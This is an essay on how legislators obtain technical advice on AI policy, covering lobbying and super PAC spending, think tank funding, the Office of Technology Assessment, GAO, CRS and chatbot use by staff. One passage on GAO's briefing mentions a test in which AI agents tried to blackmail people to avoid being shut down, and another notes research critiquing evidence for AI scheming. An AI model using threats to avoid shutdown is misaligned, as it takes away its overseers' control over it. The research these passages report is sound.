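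Their Idaho case is more revealing about advice from people with a stake in the outcome. In 2019 the state considered a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The software threatened the business of bail insurers, and the head of their trade association, the American Bail Coalition, played a central part in drafting the bill. He argued that nobody could check a "black box" that companies protected as a trade secret, which was a sound argument despite his motive. The bill's opponents pointed out that the existing bail system already treated poor defendants unfairly. The final law, which passed unanimously, required transparency but dropped a duty to show that the software was free of bias.

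Jacobson and colleagues expected the period of agreement to end as lobbying became better organised and AI became attached to subjects on which the parties already disagreed. Data centres are now one of those subjects. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* cites Newsweek scores on which Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 for data centres and Democrats 1.97, with higher numbers meaning more support for the industry. Frontier models are less clearly partisan, as the FRONTIER Act has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. An adviser who presents a finding about frontier models as part of the fight over data centres may therefore lose the attention of legislators from one party.

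### The money in AI policy

The watchdog groups POGO and Issue One added up some companies' federal lobbying reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* and *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Most of the election money came from two rival networks of super PACs. Leading the Future favours light federal rules that override state laws, while Public First, the network allied with Public First Action, wants stricter safeguards. The two networks' totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The table also includes Meta's spending on state campaigns, from The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*, and Anthropic's gifts, from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026).

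| Spender | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | About $7.5 million | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | POGO |
| 11 technology companies and their trade associations | $20 million | Federal lobbying, January to March 2026 | Issue One |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 2026 elections | NDTV Profit |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 2026 elections | NDTV Profit |
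| Meta | $65 million | State elections | The Decoder |
| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First Action's education and policy work | PYMNTS |

The $7.5 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on lobbying was 61% more than they spent in the same months of 2025. The largest donors to Leading the Future are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who together with their firm gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife. These figures are from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

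Groups that favour stronger AI safeguards had spent $39 million on federal races by October 20, compared with $34 million for Leading the Future, according to a CNBC count reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. These figures contradict a campaigner for AI safeguards, quoted in POGO's article, who says that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation. Lobbying may be more lopsided, though some of the companies that lobby, such as Anthropic, support some regulation.

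Anthropic's share of Public First Action's funds is uncertain. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the group's leader claimed to have raised nearly $50 million when Anthropic had given $20 million. Anthropic's share would then be about 40%, but the group would not say which of its allied organisations the claim covered. Later figures suggest a similar share. Anthropic bars the use of its $40 million in elections, and Public First says it spent $63 million on them. If both figures are right and the ban was followed, the whole network raised at least $103 million, and Anthropic supplied at most 39% of it.

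Journalists at first misread the purpose of this money. When Anthropic announced its first gift in February, Birnbaum's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, described it as support for candidates, as did many other outlets. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only when Transformer asked. The restriction matters less than it seems, because a 501(c)(4) can usually spend just under half of its money on elections. If Public First Action spends $40 million from Anthropic on education, it can spend almost as much from other donors on elections.

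Many of the other donors are unknown. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to super PACs, although the group puts accountability and transparency at the top of its policy agenda. One donor who gave openly told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

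Philanthropic support for AI safety organisations is harder to total, because it comes from many foundations and individuals and no single register lists all the grants. The best-known donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its $55 million grant to launch CSET in 2019 was about as much as Leading the Future spent on the midterms, though CSET had five years to spend it. Coefficient Giving has also supported the Horizon fellowship, which places people with technical expertise in congressional offices. A donor who wants to influence what legislators know, rather than who gets elected, would get far more for the money from grants like these than from election advertising.

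### Industry money and light regulation

Critics who say industry money buys light regulation don't have to allege bribery. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to friendly political groups before the midterms, and that spending on this scale affects who can run, who wins and what winners do in office. It compares this strategy to that of cryptocurrency companies, which spent heavily against their critics. If the strategy works, it can influence even legislators whom no super PAC mentions, because they will avoid the subject of AI regulation to keep the money out of their races.

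The 2026 results fit this argument poorly. The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, where Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act. He lost by 35% to 39%, but Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him, so the side that spent less won. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that in the general election, the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first 12 competitive races decided. Much of that money came from crypto companies, so the count is only a rough guide to what AI money achieved.

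Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won, but many were in safe seats and would have won without help. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Spending on a safe seat is better explained as an attempt to gain access to the winner than to choose one. That would fit Hall and Deardorff's account of help for allies.

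Access to a politician doesn't guarantee funders his agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Fear of the industry's money doesn't seem to have silenced its critics either, since dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies. Voters' hostility to data centres may have outweighed the money in 2026, but public opinion might not outweigh it on a subject that gets less attention.

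Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so blocking a law takes far fewer senators than passing one. Regulation also stays light if Congress does nothing. This gives the industry's money an advantage that election results don't capture, but it also means that the absence of a federal law is weak evidence that the money prevented one.

Leading the Future replies that it wants a national framework for AI, not an absence of rules. One of its affiliates endorsed Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* The endorsement gives the claim some support, although the bill would override some state laws, which the network's donors want. OpenAI has called for federal safety rules while its president funded Leading the Future, and the company says the donation was personal. He later backed out of a planned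 second gift of $25 million, after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

Little of this concerns the information legislators receive. The Digital First Project, which described itself as a non-profit that promotes "market-friendly policies", is a more relevant case. Congressional committees and the White House quoted its director, Nathan Leamer. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that the project was not a separate legal entity. It belonged to a 501(c)(4) set up by an executive of the political consultancy Targeted Victory, and more than three-quarters of that organisation's spending in 2022 and 2023 went to the consultancy. Meta had hired Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok, and the project later ran advertisements attacking TikTok.

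Nobody has shown that Meta paid for or wrote those advertisements, and the concerns they raised about TikTok were common in Congress. But a committee that quoted the project could not have known who was paying for its opinions. Leamer now runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, where the connection to the industry is easy to find.

### Safety donors and Anthropic's allies

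The industry's defenders make a similar accusation against its critics. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, a Washington Examiner investigation, Crozier (2026) argues that people close to Anthropic support organisations that warn about AI. In its strongest form, the argument is that agreement among sources counts for less if the same few donors support them all. A legislator might read a think tank's report, then a news article about it, then a briefing on it from a fellow in the office next door, and count three sources. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which could gain if regulation hampered its competitors.

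The dates make the commercial part of this argument less convincing. Open Philanthropy launched CSET two years before Anthropic existed. It seems more likely that a group of people who worried about AI went on to fund research, start a company and invest in it. Anthropic says its concern about safety is genuine. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would fall on the largest developers, probably including Anthropic, and not on small rivals. Rules against releasing powerful open-weight models would be a better example of self-interest, because Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

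Sincere donors can narrow research too. If everyone who funds a field believes that catastrophe is the main danger, few people will get grants to study whether it is unlikely. That may help explain why several policy papers cited the same student experiment on chatbots and pandemics. Nobody showed that a donor had asked for the citations, but writers who already shared the donors' view could have chosen the experiment on their own.

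Some groups with this kind of funding do publish unwelcome facts. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received money from Coefficient Giving and other safety donors, publishes Transformer. Transformer revealed the limits on Anthropic's gift and criticised Public First Action for hiding its donors, which embarrassed the side its funders would be expected to favour. This reporting is better evidence of independence than a statement on a website, though it is easier to criticise a funder's allies than the funder.

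The accusations also overlap. Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic among the companies whose money is drowning out the public, while Crozier presents the company's allies as the hidden force behind public alarm. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group, told The New Republic that he wishes none of these super PACs existed, but prefers to have some money on the side of regulation. This is a reasonable political position, but it is based on what the money supports and doesn't help readers decide whose facts to trust.

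### European think tanks and business

In Europe, critics usually complain that think tanks are too close to business. Le Goff (2025), in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*, argues that their reports on AI and the environment mostly favour light rules and concentrate on energy. He attributes this to "private capture" by industry, including the large technology companies. The focus on energy suits those companies because more efficient chips and cleaner electricity would help them expand, whereas water use, mining and the effects on local communities raise the question of whether to build at all.

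Le Goff gives only two examples. One is an event on AI and energy at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. The other is a report on data centres and electricity grids that he co-wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), which has corporate members. CERRE published the report on September 30, 2025, less than two weeks before he made his complaint at a meeting in Brazil.

His authorship gives him some inside knowledge, but it also weakens the charge, because a think tank controlled by its corporate members would be unlikely to choose an author with this view of the sector. The pattern may also arise because think tanks write for the European Commission, which wants Europe to lead in AI, and so they study how to expand data centres with less strain on the grid. In that case, officials would influence the questions as much as companies do.

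Someone could test the claim by comparing think tanks with different shares of corporate income, or the same think tank before and after a technology company joined. A legislator can do a smaller version of this in an afternoon by asking an organisation for a paper that its funders disliked, then reading a report on the same question from a group with opposing allies. In the minimum-wage example, the opposing group's report would have added dozens of studies that the first report left out.

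## Technical advice from inside parliaments and governments

Few legislative offices have time to compare rival groups' papers. A legislature can save them some of that work by funding an in-house office that gives technical advice and has no donors. The best-known example was the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

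Members of Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because the executive branch had far more scientific expertise than they did. Senator Edward Bartlett had complained in 1963 that committees often got their expert advice from the scientists who had designed a programme and would spend its money. OTA's task was to give Congress early notice of the good and bad effects of new technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA produced about 750 documents, but these included background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

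The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, either alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's director and its board could also start one, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. The board decided which studies went ahead and reviewed the major ones before release.

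A full assessment by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took one to two years, according to the office's *The Assessment Process*. Staff first checked that interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. For each major study, they assembled a panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA didn't ask the panel to agree and took responsibility for the conclusions itself. It had about 200 staff, two-thirds of them researchers. About 40% of the researchers were on temporary appointments for particular studies, so the office could change its expertise as the subjects changed.

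OTA's reports set out options without recommending one, whereas think tanks usually favour one of the options they list. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that many members of Congress would rather have a trustworthy account of the pros and cons and make up their own minds than be told what to do.

The law also gave OTA powers that no think tank has. Federal agencies had to supply the information it asked for, and its board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. The subpoena power would be especially useful for AI, because companies hold much of the technical information. However, the law barred OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities. Congress cut off OTA's money without repealing the law, so it could revive the office by funding it. The new OTA could not run its own capability evaluations unless Congress changed the law.

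### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 and wanted to shrink the government, starting with Congress. OTA cost about $22 million a year. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill that closed OTA, argued mainly that it duplicated the work of other bodies, such as the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). He also said OTA had done a good job. Some Republicans wanted to move most of its staff into CRS for $15 million a year, but the plan failed.

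Older complaints about OTA were that it was slow and politically biased. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House Science Committee, said that its reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. The main example critics gave of bias was a study of President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme, and scientists working on missile defence disputed the study's accuracy. Three outside reviewers chosen by OTA's director defended the study. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman and physicist, later said that the technology clearly wouldn't work as claimed and that OTA had said so.

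The complaint about speed seems fair. The charge of bias is harder to judge, but OTA's rules made it easier to believe. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's creation until January 1995, the year it closed, so for nearly all of OTA's existence no House Republican had a committee chair's right to request a study. The argument about duplication looks weakest in hindsight, because GAO published its first technology assessment only in 2002 and had completed 16 by April 2020.

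### The effect on congressional hearings

After OTA closed, the committees that had used it most might have been expected to call more outside experts. Ban and colleagues, whose study of witnesses also covers this period, found that they called relatively fewer. To separate the effect of the closure from other changes in Congress, they used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in committees that relied on OTA − change in other committees

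To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose researchers' share of witnesses fell from 8% to 6% in the committees that relied on OTA and rose from 7% to 7.5% in the others. The estimated effect of OTA's closure would be a fall of 2.5 percentage points, because the first group's share would presumably also have risen by half a point if OTA had stayed open.

Ban and colleagues classified the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology as reliant on OTA. These committees requested 55 OTA reports between 1990 and 1995, while the Small Business Committee requested one. They compared the two committees with the other House committees in each Congress from 1989 to 2000, using 1987-88 as the baseline. The two groups followed similar trends before the change, as the method requires.

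After the closure, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24% in the two committees, relative to other committees. The average share had been 7.3%, so it fell by about 1.8 percentage points. The two committees' total number of witnesses also fell at first but recovered in later Congresses, while the decline in researchers continued. This share is a rough measure of technical witnesses because it includes university historians, for example, but leaves out company engineers.

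House leaders also cut committee staff in 1995. The method removes the effect of those cuts if they affected every committee equally, but committees that deal with science may have depended more on their staff to find researchers. With only two committees in the affected group, a new chair with different preferences could also explain part of the result. The study is therefore better evidence about the combined cuts than about OTA alone. It still gives little support to the idea that think tanks automatically replace the expertise a legislature cuts.

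### The offices that exist now

| Body | Answers to | Speed | Example of its AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's technology team | Congress | As little as 24 hours for advice, three months for a short briefing | AI agents, September 2025 |
| Congressional Research Service | Congress | Depends on the requester's deadline | Government stakes in AI companies, August 2026 |
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | UK Parliament | Usually several months | AI in mental healthcare, January 2025 |
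| Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag | German parliament | Often a year or more | Generative AI, 2023 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | Fast enough to test some models before release | Critique of research on scheming, July 2025 |

GAO, the agency that audits federal spending for Congress, set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team grew from 49 staff to a projected 175 in 2025, including 42 people with PhDs. The team had published 32 technology assessments since 2019, including two recent ones on generative AI. It also reviews draft bills and helps members prepare for hearings, as think tanks do. GAO says it has "substantially closed" the gaps in scientific support that an outside review found in 2019, but it is assessing its own work. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer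 that the team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

GAO's two-page briefing on AI agents, *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), shows that an in-house office can leave out the same details as anyone else. It explains clearly how an agent collects data, evaluates it and acts, but it doesn't describe the instructions or set-up for a test it mentions, in which AI agents tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. It also cites a finding that the best agent tested could complete about 30% of software tasks alone, but doesn't name the agent. At the doubling rate METR reports, the length of task an agent could complete would have grown about fifteenfold between September 2025 and November 2026. The only outside publication the briefing lists is a paper from CSET, the Georgetown think tank, so legislators who turn to GAO instead of think tanks may still be getting think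 tank research.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives analysts a four-step method for comparing American AI with that of other countries, based on science and technology, human capital, governance and the economy. The method could make future comparisons more consistent, but a legislator who wants to know whether the United States is ahead will still need someone to apply it.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, does research on every subject for members of Congress and their staff. The House Appropriations Committee's fiscal 2026 bill proposed $141 million for it. CRS keeps requests confidential, so a staffer can ask what a token is without a lobbyist or a rival office finding out. When a deadline is too short for a full memo, its analysts ask what the member most urgently needs to know. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private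 AI Firms* (2026) is a good example of its work on AI policy, but the report is about who benefits from the wealth AI creates, so a legislator deciding how to test a model would need another source.

A board of MPs, peers and outside experts oversees Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which serves both Houses. Outside specialists review its short briefings, many of which are written by doctoral students on temporary fellowships. Like OTA, POST avoids recommendations. Its briefings help MPs understand a subject, but they may take too long for an MP who has to table an amendment next week.

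The German parliament's office has operated since 1990. Transformer notes that the office produced a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch. OTA would usually have taken at least twice as long. This suggests that a permanent office with staff and a procedure already in place can respond quickly to a new technology.

Unlike these parliamentary offices, the UK AI Security Institute can test frontier models itself. The government exempted it from the usual limits on civil service pay so it could compete for technical staff. But it is part of a government department, so MPs mostly see what the institute and its ministers choose to publish. Its researchers do publish some inconvenient work. Summerfield and colleagues, for example, criticised the evidence for AI scheming, one of the dangers the institute exists to study.

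### The *International AI Safety Report*

Countries can also share the work of reviewing the evidence. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, world leaders called for an international scientific report on AI, and editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 30 people write it. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

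The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, makes no specific policy recommendations. This makes it easier for governments with very different policies to use, because they can accept the same account of an experiment without agreeing on how to respond. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on the technical content, but the writers make the final decisions about the text. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States, which may reduce the report's influence in Congress.

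People from think tanks, including GovAI, the Carnegie Endowment and the London-based Demos, help write the report as well as review its drafts. Companies such as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also review the drafts. The writers decide which comments to accept, so no company or think tank can veto a sentence. A legislator who gets the same finding from the report and from GovAI should check whether both rely on the same study before treating them as independent sources.

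The report makes no recommendations, but its choice of topics still reflects judgements about what matters. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable AI systems. Bengio and colleagues chose this narrower scope partly to avoid repeating the work of a United Nations panel. A legislator working on discrimination in hiring would therefore find less on that subject in the newer edition. It is probably the best place to start on frontier models, although a yearly report can't keep up with individual test results.

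### Fellowships

Unlike a report, a fellow with technical expertise can sit in a meeting and point out that a draft clause makes no technical sense. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical expertise in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship trains people who already work in Congress or the administration, so it adds no staff to their offices.

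Horizon can pay its fellows' salaries while they work for the government, so an office gets a technical specialist for free. Hall and Deardorff would call this a legislative subsidy. The help can outlast the fellowship, since many fellows receive offers of permanent jobs.

The free labour has drawn criticism because of who pays for it. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Coefficient Giving and received $11.8 million more in 2023 from a second organisation run by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, support limits on selling advanced chips to China, and at least two Horizon fellows worked on such limits. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and later introduced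 a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest and accused the AI industry of inserting its staff into Congress. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows span the political spectrum, and that host offices decide what fellows work on. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays opposing heavy regulation and disputing the view that AI could cause a catastrophe.

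Stretton's description of Horizon as a channel for the industry doesn't fit its funding well, because the largest known donations came from Moskovitz's philanthropies, although he was also an early investor in Anthropic. Banks, a Republican critical of China, had his own reasons to restrict chip sales. Horizon's reply is convincing on whether it gives fellows instructions, but less convincing on whether the programme mostly attracts people who already share its main donors' concerns, which can happen without any screening. An office could reduce this risk by disclosing who pays a fellow and asking a permanent staffer to check the fellow's work on subjects that matter to the donor.

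Kosar welcomes privately funded fellowships, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government, but asks why Congress relies on them when it could hire the same people itself. Volunteers are cheaper. Noveck's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* describes a Federation of American Scientists programme in which more than 600 scientists supplied information and questions for over 40 congressional hearings. Such help suits hearings well because an expert can write in ten minutes a good technical question that can take a busy staffer a day.

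### Chatbots as a rival source

Of the policymakers and senior staff surveyed in 2026, 27% said AI informs their views, and Hawkins reported that six in ten use it at least once a day, most often for background research. Daily use is higher among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%), and 13% of Democrats avoid AI entirely, compared with 5% of Republicans. The survey covered federal agencies and the administration as well as Congress, so the figures may be different for legislators alone.

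Chatbots already compete directly with think tanks. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* describes a subcommittee that used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. A Senate committee staffer told the Washington Examiner about using ChatGPT to get through 40- or 50-page agency reports. In South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, one state senator uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing bills.

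A chatbot answers in seconds and can explain the same point repeatedly, which helps an aide who has half an hour a year for AI policy. A good chatbot can probably explain training compute more clearly than most policy papers, and it can adapt the explanation to what the aide already knows. But The Post found that chatbots occasionally make up bills. A fluent summary may also leave out the same caveats that a news article does. Senator Tommy Tuberville compared using ChatGPT to talking to an expert, but added that "you don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct".

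Congress has rules for chatbots, but many staffers don't know them. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot and also allows ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One staffer for Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted an amendment summary that still included the words "Claude responded". House guidance forbids staff to enter constituents' information or let AI finalise legislation, but nobody The Post spoke to knew of anyone disciplined for breaking the rules. In *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026), Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional staff, says the technology offices have approved the tools without providing much training.

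The companies that make these chatbots have a stake in AI legislation, which is a good reason to check whether the answers favour them. An office could put the same question about the FRONTIER Act to chatbots from two competing companies, then ask CRS about any disagreement. Think tanks are building their own AI tools for analysing policy, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, so staff will also need to know who chose a tool's sources and instructions.

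### CRS's trial of AI bill summaries

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has a backlog of bills to summarise, so over two years it tested six AI models on about 1,000 of them. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that fewer than 3% of the results met CRS standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, reports that the models produced 3,000 summaries, so fewer than 90 would have passed. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) reports that Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five specialists.

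The result should seriously worry a staffer who pastes AI summaries straight into briefings. It is weaker evidence about what the best models can do now, because it combines results from two years in which models improved quickly. It also counts only the summaries that were good enough to publish, a higher standard than being useful as a first draft. A summary with one wrong date would presumably fail, but an analyst might correct it faster than they could write a new one. CRS could find out by timing analysts as they write some summaries from scratch and correct AI drafts of others.

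Donfried said she was not confident that AI models could produce accurate analysis and advised members to come to CRS first, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. CRS competes with chatbots for members' questions, so she had an interest in saying this, but she was also asking for money to use more AI. CRS now plans to use it for smaller tasks, such as identifying which bills will soon reach the floor so that analysts can summarise those first. The Library of Congress has separately asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform that would serve CRS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

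### In-house advice compared with outside groups

Cost is a weak reason not to have more in-house advice. OTA's $22 million is worth about $45 million today, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million a year. The two rival networks of AI super PACs spent more than that on the 2026 elections. Politics is the harder problem, because voters often think Congress already has too many staff. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to restart OTA, but the final spending law left it out.

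Outside groups are usually faster. Fathom could publish a comparison of three proposals while Congress was still discussing them, whereas an OTA assessment might have arrived after the vote. A revived OTA would be poorly suited to judging what the latest models can do, because an 18-month study would describe models that developers had already replaced. It would be more useful on subjects that change slowly, such as whether watermarks survive editing or how inspectors could keep track of chips. GAO's quick consultations are better suited to questions about a draft bill.

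In-house offices have no donors, but they depend on the legislators who set their budgets. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had equal numbers from each party on its board and a rule against making recommendations, but Congress still defunded it. A 2023 bill from Rep. Takano would have let any member of Congress request a study. This would give the minority party a stronger reason to defend the office, though it could bring in far more requests than the staff could handle.

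GAO's technology team may be safer than a separate office because it belongs to a large agency that Congress needs for other work. But it is less secure than its growth suggests. CRS pointed out in 2020 that Congress had never given GAO specific legal authority for technology assessments and had instead relied on instructions in reports accompanying spending bills. A future Congress could shrink the team without the public debate that closing a separate office would cause.

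Even a well-funded in-house office would leave plenty of work for outside groups. Within days, GAO's technology team could give the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act at least a preliminary answer on whether anyone has a reliable way to measure the risks that the bill's independent verifiers would have to assess. But it would not recruit co-sponsors, campaign for the bill, or tell members how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI.
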